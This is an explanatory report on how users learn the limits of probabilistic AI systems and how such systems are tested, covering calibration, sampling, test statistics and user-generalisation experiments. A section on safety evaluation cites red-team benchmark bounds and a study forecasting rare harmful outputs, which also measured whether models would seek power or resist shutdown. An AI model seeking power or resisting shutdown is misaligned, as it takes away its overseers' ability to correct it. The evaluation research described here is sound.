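# How users learn the limits of probabilistic AI systems, and how such systems should be tested

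## How systems with variable outputs differ from software with fixed behaviour

A probabilistic AI system is a program whose output depends on estimated probabilities. Chatbots are the best-known kind. Other kinds include agents, which are chatbots with access to tools such as a database or a payment system, and classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone with the specification can check whether an output is correct. A probabilistic system gets its behaviour from examples, and no document lists the right output for each input. Users have to learn its limits from experience or from other people, and those who build or buy it have to test it knowing that it may fail a trial it has already passed.

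### One expense claim, three systems

An employee pays $62 for a dinner with a client and wants to be reimbursed. Company policy allows meals up to $75 a head, with a receipt.

Suppose first that the company uses a web form. The employee enters the amount, the date and the number of guests and uploads the receipt, and the program applies the policy as a programmer wrote it. The same entries give every employee the same result until somebody changes the rules. If the receipt is missing, a red message appears next to the empty field. Some faults produce no message. For example, a form that treats pounds as dollars will underpay every claim from London. Because the fault affects every such claim, whoever notices one underpayment can reproduce it, find the line of code responsible and correct them all.

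A classifier would instead estimate the probability that the claim breaks policy, say 0.31. It bases this estimate on patterns in thousands of old claims, and other software compares it with a cut-off. Nobody can point to a line of code that explains why this dinner scored 0.31, or why the same dinner scores 0.52 when the restaurant's name is spelt differently.

With a chatbot, the employee describes the dinner in a sentence, and the chatbot replies that it is claimable under section 4.2 because a client was present. That may well be right, but the chatbot may give the opposite answer if a colleague words the question differently or the employee asks again. If section 4.2 is actually about taxis, the employee can't detect the error from the tone of the answer.

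*Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports that much of the AI in business software picks a queue for a support ticket or flags an odd transaction, and that in many firms the software does this by having a language model write text and then extracting a label from it. This is indirect, as *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) points out, and the model's own probability for its answer is usually unavailable or unreliable. "Decision models" take a question in words and, without generating text, return a choice, a score or a yes/no answer with a probability attached. This makes them classifiers that anyone can set up by typing. TypeSafe AI's Jev (September 2026) was the first to attract wide notice.

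*InsClaimBench* (2026) measured the same sort of decision in insurance. It tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic claim files for car, property and health insurance. The models were right about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and right about both the decision and the amount in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who worked through about a tenth of the case families, averaged 97% on the decision. The six models did not include the strongest of the time, so the percentages will date quickly, but the design of the test is more durable. Experts wrote fixed logic that computed the reference answers from the facts of each case, so a form that applied this logic to facts already sorted into fields would have scored 100% by construction, but it could not have read the files to find those facts.

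The same test shows how small errors add up. The best score on single rules ("did the policyholder disclose this truthfully?") was 95.5%, but no model got every rule right in more than 37% of cases. An average case involves about 23 such judgements, and 0.955 to the power of 23 is about 0.35, so a low rate of scattered errors is enough to produce a figure close to 37%.

### Sampling and thresholds

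A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. From the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

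In one worked example, a system handling a customer's refund request has four possible next steps, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking a question and 2% for denying the request. With the same scores, the probability of denial falls to about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 8% at 2. So at a temperature of 1, the system will still turn away about one customer in fifty, even though denial has the lowest score by a wide margin. Since each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, an early difference can lead to a different conversation or, in an agent, a different action. An operator can remove the random selection by setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the top-scoring token, but identical requests can still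 produce different outputs because of the hardware and shared servers.

A classifier normally produces a score that reflects its uncertainty, and a threshold turns that score into a decision without random sampling. If 40 of 1,000 expense claims break policy, a threshold of 0.5 might flag 25 of them along with 10 compliant claims. A threshold of 0.2 might flag 36 of them, but also 90 compliant claims. Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses, and no setting eliminates both unless the scores separate the two groups completely.

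The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a claim has probability p of breaking policy, flagging it has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F / (F + M). If a needless check costs $10 of a clerk's time and a missed bad claim costs $90, the threshold should be 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 is right only when the two errors cost the same. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) report seeing people leave decision models at the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. The formula also assumes that the scores are calibrated (discussed below), so that a score of 0.10 means a one in ten chance that the claim breaks policy.

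### Variation by run, wording and version

Some variation in output is harmless. "You can claim the dinner" and "The dinner is claimable" mean the same thing in different words. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives this as one reason why the usual method of conventional software testing, comparing output with an expected text, is unreliable here. Variation becomes a problem when the decision itself changes, which can happen between runs, with the wording of the request, or between versions of the system.

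Variation by run means that the same request can get different verdicts on different runs. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a language model compared two chatbots' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Its verdict was the same all ten times on 40 prompts and varied on the other 10, although the overall winner never changed. Decision models seem steadier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the decision model Jev changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of items over five passes through a set of graded chemistry answers. All of these items had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. This is to be expected when a threshold decides the verdict, since a small change in the score can flip the verdict only if the score is already near the threshold.

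Wording can matter far more. Commey tested a small model, Qwen 2.5, on questions that it had to answer from supplied documents, with citations. It met the requirements in 26 of 30 cases, but in only 9 after Commey appended generic rules to the user's prompt. A test of one small model on 30 cases is too limited to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere, but it shows that an addition meant to improve a prompt can make the answers worse.

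Outputs can vary between versions of a model. The provider may replace the model without changing its name, so a request that worked yesterday may fail today.

Someone who rewords a question and gets a different verdict cannot immediately tell whether the wording or chance caused the change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measured how much each model's verdicts varied when nothing had changed, before altering the text. Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected twelve responses from Jev to each of 30 questions about legal documents. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times on 24 of the questions, but its answers to three of those 24 were wrong.

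### How visible an error is

The harm a wrong output does depends a good deal on error visibility, which is how easily the person using the output can tell that it is wrong.

Some errors are immediately visible, as when code will not run or the expense form shows a red message. Designers can sometimes make other errors visible too. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a billing check in which fixed rules settle part of the question and a language model judges whether the medical notes support each item on the bill. The model must support its verdict with a passage quoted from the notes. If it returns no valid passage, the software discards the verdict and records the result as "incomplete", with the cause. This exposes missing quotations, but the check would still accept a verdict based on a real quotation that the model had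 misread.

Other errors come to light only if somebody checks. Any employee can check the chatbot's reference to "section 4.2" by opening the policy, but this takes the minute that the chatbot was supposed to save. A decision model gives the user no reference or reasoning to check because, as *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) notes, it returns numbers without any justification.

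Some errors are visible only to an expert. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language model checked eleven loan applications against a bank's lending policy. It flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions the bank already knew about and found others that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral, but some of its flags were wrong. One of the two exceptions it missed was the absence of covenants, the conditions a borrower promises to keep. An omission like this is hard to catch because a reader has to know what should have been there. Correct answers can also hide errors. In *InsClaimBench*, models sometimes reached the right payment after misjudging an earlier step, which a supervisor who checked only the payment would have missed.

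The last kind of error is one that nobody notices. If the classifier approves an expense claim that breaks policy, the company pays it and closes the file. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that automatic filtering can hide information the user would have wanted. Users are unlikely to notice that such information is missing. An employee whose honest claim is rejected will write to the finance department, but nobody reports a bad claim that was approved. A manager who moves the threshold until the complaints stop will therefore have fewer false alarms but more misses, and may mistake the lack of complaints for an improvement.

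### Error boundary, reliance and calibration

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *error boundary* for what the user needs to know. The error boundary of a system h is a function f that takes an input x and the system's output h(x), and returns true if that output is correct and false if it is not. People easily confuse it with the decision boundary. For the expense classifier, the decision boundary separates the claims it flags from those it passes, while the error boundary separates the claims it gets right from those it gets wrong. Errors occur on both sides of the decision boundary.

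Bansal and colleagues write the user's approximation of f as a function m from x′ to true or false, where x′ stands for the features the user can see. These may differ from the features the system uses. Suppose the classifier reads the merchant code that a card company attaches to each payment, while the manager sees only the restaurant's name. Errors that depend entirely on the code will look random to the manager, who cannot learn their pattern from any number of examples. With a chatbot, the same input can produce a right output on one run and a wrong one on the next, so f no longer has a fixed value for each input, and the most anyone can know is how often the output is right.

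*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. Where m and f disagree, the user will either act on a wrong output (*overreliance*) or reject a correct one (*underreliance*).

Three more terms describe how well confidence tracks correctness, and an invented example shows how they differ. Two versions of an expense chatbot give the same ten verdicts, seven of them right, but state different levels of confidence. A manager sees only the verdicts, not the confidence levels, and decides which to accept.

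| Claim | Verdict is | Confidence, version A | Confidence, version B | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |
| 2 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |
| 3 | wrong | 70% | 90% | accepts |
| 4 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |
| 5 | right | 70% | 99% | rejects |
| 6 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 90% | accepts |
| 8 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 90% | rejects |
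| 10 | right | 70% | 99% | accepts |

*Model calibration* is the match between the confidence a system states and how often it is right at that confidence. Version A is perfectly calibrated on these ten claims because it states 70% for each and is right on seven. Version B is badly overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 96%. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Version B discriminates better, since rejecting every verdict below 95% catches all three errors. Rescaling can correct version B's overconfidence, but it cannot help version A identify errors because version A gives every claim the same figure.

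*User calibration* is the match between a person's estimate of how often the system is right and its actual accuracy. If the manager expected nine correct verdicts in ten, the estimate was 20 percentage points too high. The manager's discrimination was also weak, because the manager accepted six of the seven right verdicts but also two of the three wrong ones (overreliance on claims 3 and 7, underreliance on claim 5). A person can improve on one measure without improving on the other. For example, learning that the true rate is 70% would correct the manager's estimate but would not show which three verdicts to reject.

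### What interface research adds

Long before chatbots, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) described two gulfs between people and machines in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and the person's understanding of whether it did what they wanted. Their example of a good interface was a screen on which users plot data by drawing lines between icons. If the graph is not what they wanted, they erase the lines and draw different ones. Both gulfs are narrow in this interface because the action resembles the intention and the result is visible.

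*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that a chatbot narrows the gulf of execution, since the employee can simply type the question. It may also widen the gulf of evaluation, since the answer comes from a probabilistic process and takes work to interpret and judge. The paper adds a "gulf of envisioning", the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that makes good use of what the model can do. This gulf has three parts. The employee with the dinner receipt may not know whether the chatbot has this year's policy (the capability gap), whether to mention that a client was present (the instruction gap), or what a sound answer would look like (the intentionality gap). Hardly any of this arises on the web form, because the designer has already decided what the task is and which facts count. The account is theoretical and draws on cognitive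 science. It does not measure how wide the gulf is for actual users.

The difference between machines and people does not explain the difficulty. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the pocket calculator as a counterexample. It is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect.

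Interface designers have long aimed for consistency, so that similar actions have similar results. Amershi and colleagues observed that many AI components are inherently inconsistent, and that their frequent errors also make it hard to follow another design principle, error prevention. Their 18 guidelines therefore largely concern how to handle errors and change. Under these guidelines, a product should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong, make correction easy, do less when the user's goal is uncertain, and tell users when its capabilities change. Apple's *Mistakes*, a page of guidance for app developers, also treats mistakes as inevitable and advises designers to anticipate them.

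Work on generative tools defends the inconsistency. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) concedes that such tools violate the consistency principle, but calls their variability "a core strength" because it lets users explore a range of possible results. The later version, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024), separates exploring from optimising, where the user wants one output that meets a standard. The defence is convincing for exploration, where ten different logos are better than one, but not for the expense claim, where two employees who ate the same dinner should get the same answer. For cases closer to the expense claim, the 2024 paper recommends making uncertainty visible and adding friction, meaning steps that slow the user down at important decisions. It also distinguishes flaws in the output from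 mismatches between what the user meant, what they wrote in the prompt and what the model produced. Better models could in principle remove the flaws but not the mismatches.

The evidence for these guidelines is mostly designers' judgement. Amershi and colleagues had 49 practitioners look for the guidelines in 20 products, and Weisz and colleagues had 18 do much the same with nine applications. Both exercises tested whether the guidance was clear and relevant, but not whether users catch more errors when a product follows it. Designers also can't follow the advice to tell users how often a system is wrong unless someone has measured its error rate.

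## What statistics allows anyone to conclude from a limited number of trials

Suppose an employee has asked the expense chatbot 20 questions and got 20 right answers, and a tester has run it on 500 prepared questions. Both want to use their sample to estimate how often the chatbot will be wrong across a much larger set of future questions, so the same mathematics applies. The tester has more data and usually a better record of where it came from.

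### Runs without a failure

Suppose the chatbot errs with probability p on each question, independently of the others. The chance of n right answers in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 5%, a run of 20 right answers has a chance of 0.95^20, or 36%, so it would surprise nobody. With an error rate of 30%, the chance is under 0.1%. The usual convention is to rule out every error rate at which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

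(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 13.9%, so 20 right answers in a row are compatible with a chatbot that gets about one question in seven wrong. A single mistake among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%. Lowering it to 1% requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 trials without a mistake.

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Under this "rule of three", 300 clean trials give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The approximation is slightly too high for short runs (15% for 20 trials). The rule comes from medicine, where a small trial often records no case of a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the warning that zero observed events do not imply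 zero risk.

The "95%" means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will be right at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular chatbot errs on less than 13.9% of questions may not be 95%, because it also depends on which error rates were plausible before the test. If every error rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the difference is small, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 13.3%.

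*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies these bounds to safety tests. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete all 520 requests without a failure 59% of the time.

Kaur treats clean results as evidence, but how much they should change anyone's mind depends on how common the failure would otherwise be. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of requests or on 0.5%. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. The evidence needed also depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless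 delay, Kaur's formula requires 915 clean trials for rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%.

### Trials that are not a fair sample

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and come from the tasks that matter. Users seldom meet either condition. Five rewordings of one question about one dinner, for example, are not five independent trials. The employee's 20 questions were also probably all about meals, in which case the 14% applies only to questions about meals. As Kaur points out, trials without failures on one set of inputs place no limit on the failure rate in a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. If a tenth of next year's questions will be about foreign travel, which the employee has never tried, all of those could fail, so the bound for the whole year is 0.9 × 13.9% plus 10%, or 22.5%.

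The employee also has to recognise every error. Someone who would notice only half of them can conclude from 20 apparently right answers that noticeable errors occur less than 14% of the time, but errors overall could occur up to 28% of the time. Colleagues' stories help little, because three complaints about the chatbot might come from ten questions or from ten thousand. For this reason, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, decline to calculate failure rates from incident reports. They add that evidence about a system may stop being valid when its model, instructions or tools change.

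Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, advise testers to make the test set resemble what users actually submit. They treat high scores combined with unhappy users as a sign that it doesn't. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second safety benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

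Independence is the harder condition for testers to meet, because test questions are often variants of one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the effect of this with school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied between them. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates.

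A formula from survey research, the design effect, gives the approximate cost of grouping:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten groups of ten have a design effect of 7.7, and the 100 problems carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects carried as much information as about 26 tasks picked at random from the whole set.

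Standard calculations do not account for this problem. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval stayed as narrow as before but contained the true score only 51% of the time. Corrections that use only the test results work poorly when there are few groups, and they fail with a single group because one project provides no information about how much projects differ. Qiu instead took ρ from earlier results and widened the intervals accordingly, after which they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. The published results of ten earlier programming agents were enough to plan the test of a new one, although agents vary and the estimate holds only for a typical agent.

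### Error bars for a test score

Most systems make some errors in any long test, so the tester reports a score and needs to know how far it might be from the true figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score. For questions marked right or wrong, with a share s right out of n, it is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If the expense chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, the standard error is 4 points and the interval is 72% to 88%. The same formula, turned round, gives the size of test needed. Rudd and colleagues calculate that a system expected to score 80% needs about 246 questions for a margin of 5 points either way. A margin of 1 point takes about 6,150, because the number of questions grows with the square of the precision.

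Miller also gives a version of the standard error formula for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, this version produced a standard error of 1.34 points for one model, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of a large number of independent results follows an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation. If the chatbot answers all 20 of the employee's questions correctly, s(1 − s) is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the chatbot could never fail. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the results by computer,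 doesn't help when all 20 answers are right, because every resample also contains only right answers.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that remains reliable near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. Both give about 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19. The 84% lower limit corresponds to an error rate of 16%, slightly higher than the 13.9% above, because a two-sided interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. Either takes only a few lines of code.

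Their evidence comes from simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. The main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method, but it still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation in further simulations with other distributions. Bowyer and colleagues also respond to the objection that the approximation is good enough when its conditions hold. They reply that a tester can't easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives have no added drawback on large tests.

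They prefer the Wilson interval to the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which extends the bound for clean runs to tests with some failures but tends to be wider than necessary. Kaur recommends the exact interval for safety tests, where excess width is easier to accept because it makes the tester more cautious about declaring a system safe.

### More questions or more runs

A chatbot's score would change if the tester had picked other questions, and it might also change if the tester ran the same questions again. Miller separates the two sources of variation. With n questions and K runs of each,

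variance of the score = (Q + R/K) / n

where Q is the variance between questions, some being harder than others, and R is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. More questions shrink both.

In Miller's illustration, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so Q is 1/12 and R is 1/6. The table uses these values for four test designs.

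| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to mark | Standard error, for all similar questions | Standard error, for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

Asking 400 different questions once each gives a smaller error than asking 100 questions four times each, although both produce 400 answers. The error is even smaller than with 100 questions asked 100 times each. Repeating questions still makes sense when runs are cheap but an expert has to write and check each new question. Treating 400 answers to 100 questions as 400 independent results is a mistake, because it ignores that the answers are grouped by question.

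Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, unless the system will operate at that setting. At zero, a model always gets right the true/false questions that it previously got right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong those that it previously got right 40% of the time. In the illustration, this triples Q, the part of the variance that repetition cannot reduce. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, so the test no longer measures the system that people will use.

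The last two columns of the table answer different questions, and a test report should make clear which one it is answering. NIST, the US standards agency, starts from this distinction in its current guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider range of questions that the set represents. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The employee who wants to know about next year's claims needs generalized accuracy.

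NIST asks testers to state their statistical model and its assumptions, but does not prescribe a single formula. Its report demonstrates a "generalized linear mixed model", which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. On results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method gave scores similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. It also requires more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

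The method also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Scores differed more from question to question on the table problems, while the models were less consistent on the logic problems when asked the same question again. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic test. NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for the whole benchmark testing process. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes three stages: choosing a benchmark to suit a stated aim, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

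Testing agents on an unlimited number of tasks can still leave most of the uncertainty in the results. Each agent runs its language model inside a "scaffold", the software that turns the model's outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks, using a coefficient that runs from 0, when a ranking is all noise, to 1, when it would stay the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because a model that did well in one scaffold could do badly in another and most of the benchmarks had tried only two or three. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10. A company can therefore trust such a ranking more if it is buying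 a complete agent than if it plans to put the top-ranked model into its own software.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000. A service that answers a million questions a day will produce about ten such failures daily. Kaur's calculations show that a test that only counts passes and failures would have to be impractically large to detect failures this rare reliably. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this limit by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

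A model that refuses a query once may still give a harmful answer on one run in a thousand. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by running the query many times or, for a specific piece of text, by calculating the model's probability of generating that text. They then fit a trend to the ten queries with the highest values and extrapolate the trend to a larger number of queries.

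Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest query has a probability of 1%. To extrapolate to more queries, the method assumes that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of one third gives 3.1, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 4.6%. For 100,000 queries, the figure is about 13%. The full method fits a straight line to −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not for all.

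Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, all since superseded, with up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole distribution was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake in this setting, 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method.

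Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment counted any response that contained a key term, and its forecasts of the highest risk were much more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does elsewhere.

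The extrapolation can fail because a trend fitted to ten queries depends heavily on which queries were sampled, and a small sample may contain none of the kind that causes the worst failures. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, but people who want to misuse a system change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation by a factor of at most 1,000. They expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but getting there from a test of 1,000 queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked the forecasts that far.

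## Experiments on how people generalise from a system's successes and failures

The employee whose 20 questions were all about meals has no statistical basis for judging how the expense chatbot handles travel. But anyone who sees a chatbot explain the meal policy correctly still forms some expectation of how it will handle taxi receipts or exchange rates, and uses or avoids it accordingly. Since 2019, researchers have run experiments on how people form these expectations and where people go wrong.

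### Learning when one system errs

Bansal and colleagues studied a simple case, in which one system's errors follow a rule and users find out after every decision whether the system was right. In their online game, participants saw objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on a simulated assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". Participants could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that supplied the right label. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. Accepting therefore earned more on average than computing only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

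The software decided at random which objects counted as defective, so nobody could become good at inspection, and the only thing participants could learn was when Marvin erred. One participant played a game in which Marvin was wrong only about small circles. After a costly mistake, the participant began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money several times on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After one more slip on a red circle, the participant made no further mistakes. The participant's initial rule ("small red circles") was too narrow, while distrusting Marvin on every small object would have been too broad.

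Participants earned more when the rule describing all of Marvin's errors had one condition ("red and square") than when it had two ("red and square, or small and circular"). They earned less as the number of visible features grew. In some versions, Marvin was always right about objects that didn't fit the rule and wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of those that did. The share of participants who made the right decision rose over time in all these versions, although randomness made the rule harder to learn. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

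This last version is the closest to a chatbot, which can err on any question, but its payoffs may have made people look worse at learning than they are. Outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. Participants who kept pressing "compute" gave up very little, so some may have seen no reason to work out the pattern. Bansal and colleagues probably also made people look better at learning than they are by dropping the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 people they hired for each version. They did this to exclude careless workers, but it may also have excluded people who tried to learn the rule and failed.

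They advise developers to consider how easily users can learn when a system errs, and sometimes to accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a simpler error boundary. That boundary can also move when the developer updates the system, a problem covered in a later section.

### From one answer to another question

Marvin did one job, and the objects had only a few features. A chatbot's users can ask it about anything, so they have to guess how well it will answer questions unlike those they have tried. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern behind these guesses the *human generalisation function*. The function maps a question that someone has seen a model answer, together with the model's answer, to that person's belief that the model will answer some other question correctly.

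To measure it, they asked people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. The respondents then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from chemistry and law to tracking soccer players who swap positions.

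In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change people's beliefs. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a TV sitcom is little evidence about arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and picked most of the later pairs from those it ranked highest. Because of this selection, the 18,972 judgements they collected are good evidence of which answers people find informative, but poor evidence of how often people change their minds in ordinary use.

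When people revised their beliefs, they did so predictably. Given one pair of questions where beliefs had changed and one where they had not, BERT ranked the pair with the change higher 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the observed answer was correct did so 60% of the time. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Over a large random set of pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

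These beliefs determine which questions people give a model, and so how useful it is to them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. On any fixed test, B does at least as well as A. But a user who tries both may correctly conclude that A can do only arithmetic, and mistakenly assume that B can do all mathematics. If the user then gives A 100 arithmetic questions and gives B 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, A answers all of its questions correctly and B only two-thirds.

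They prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question that the other does, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. This is because people might give the weaker model only questions that it gets right, and give the stronger one some that it gets wrong. The proof shows that a better model can do worse in use, but not that this often happens. "Worse" here means a lower share of right answers. But model B gave the user 200 right answers and model A gave 100, so B is the worse choice only if 100 wrong answers do more harm than 100 extra right ones do good.

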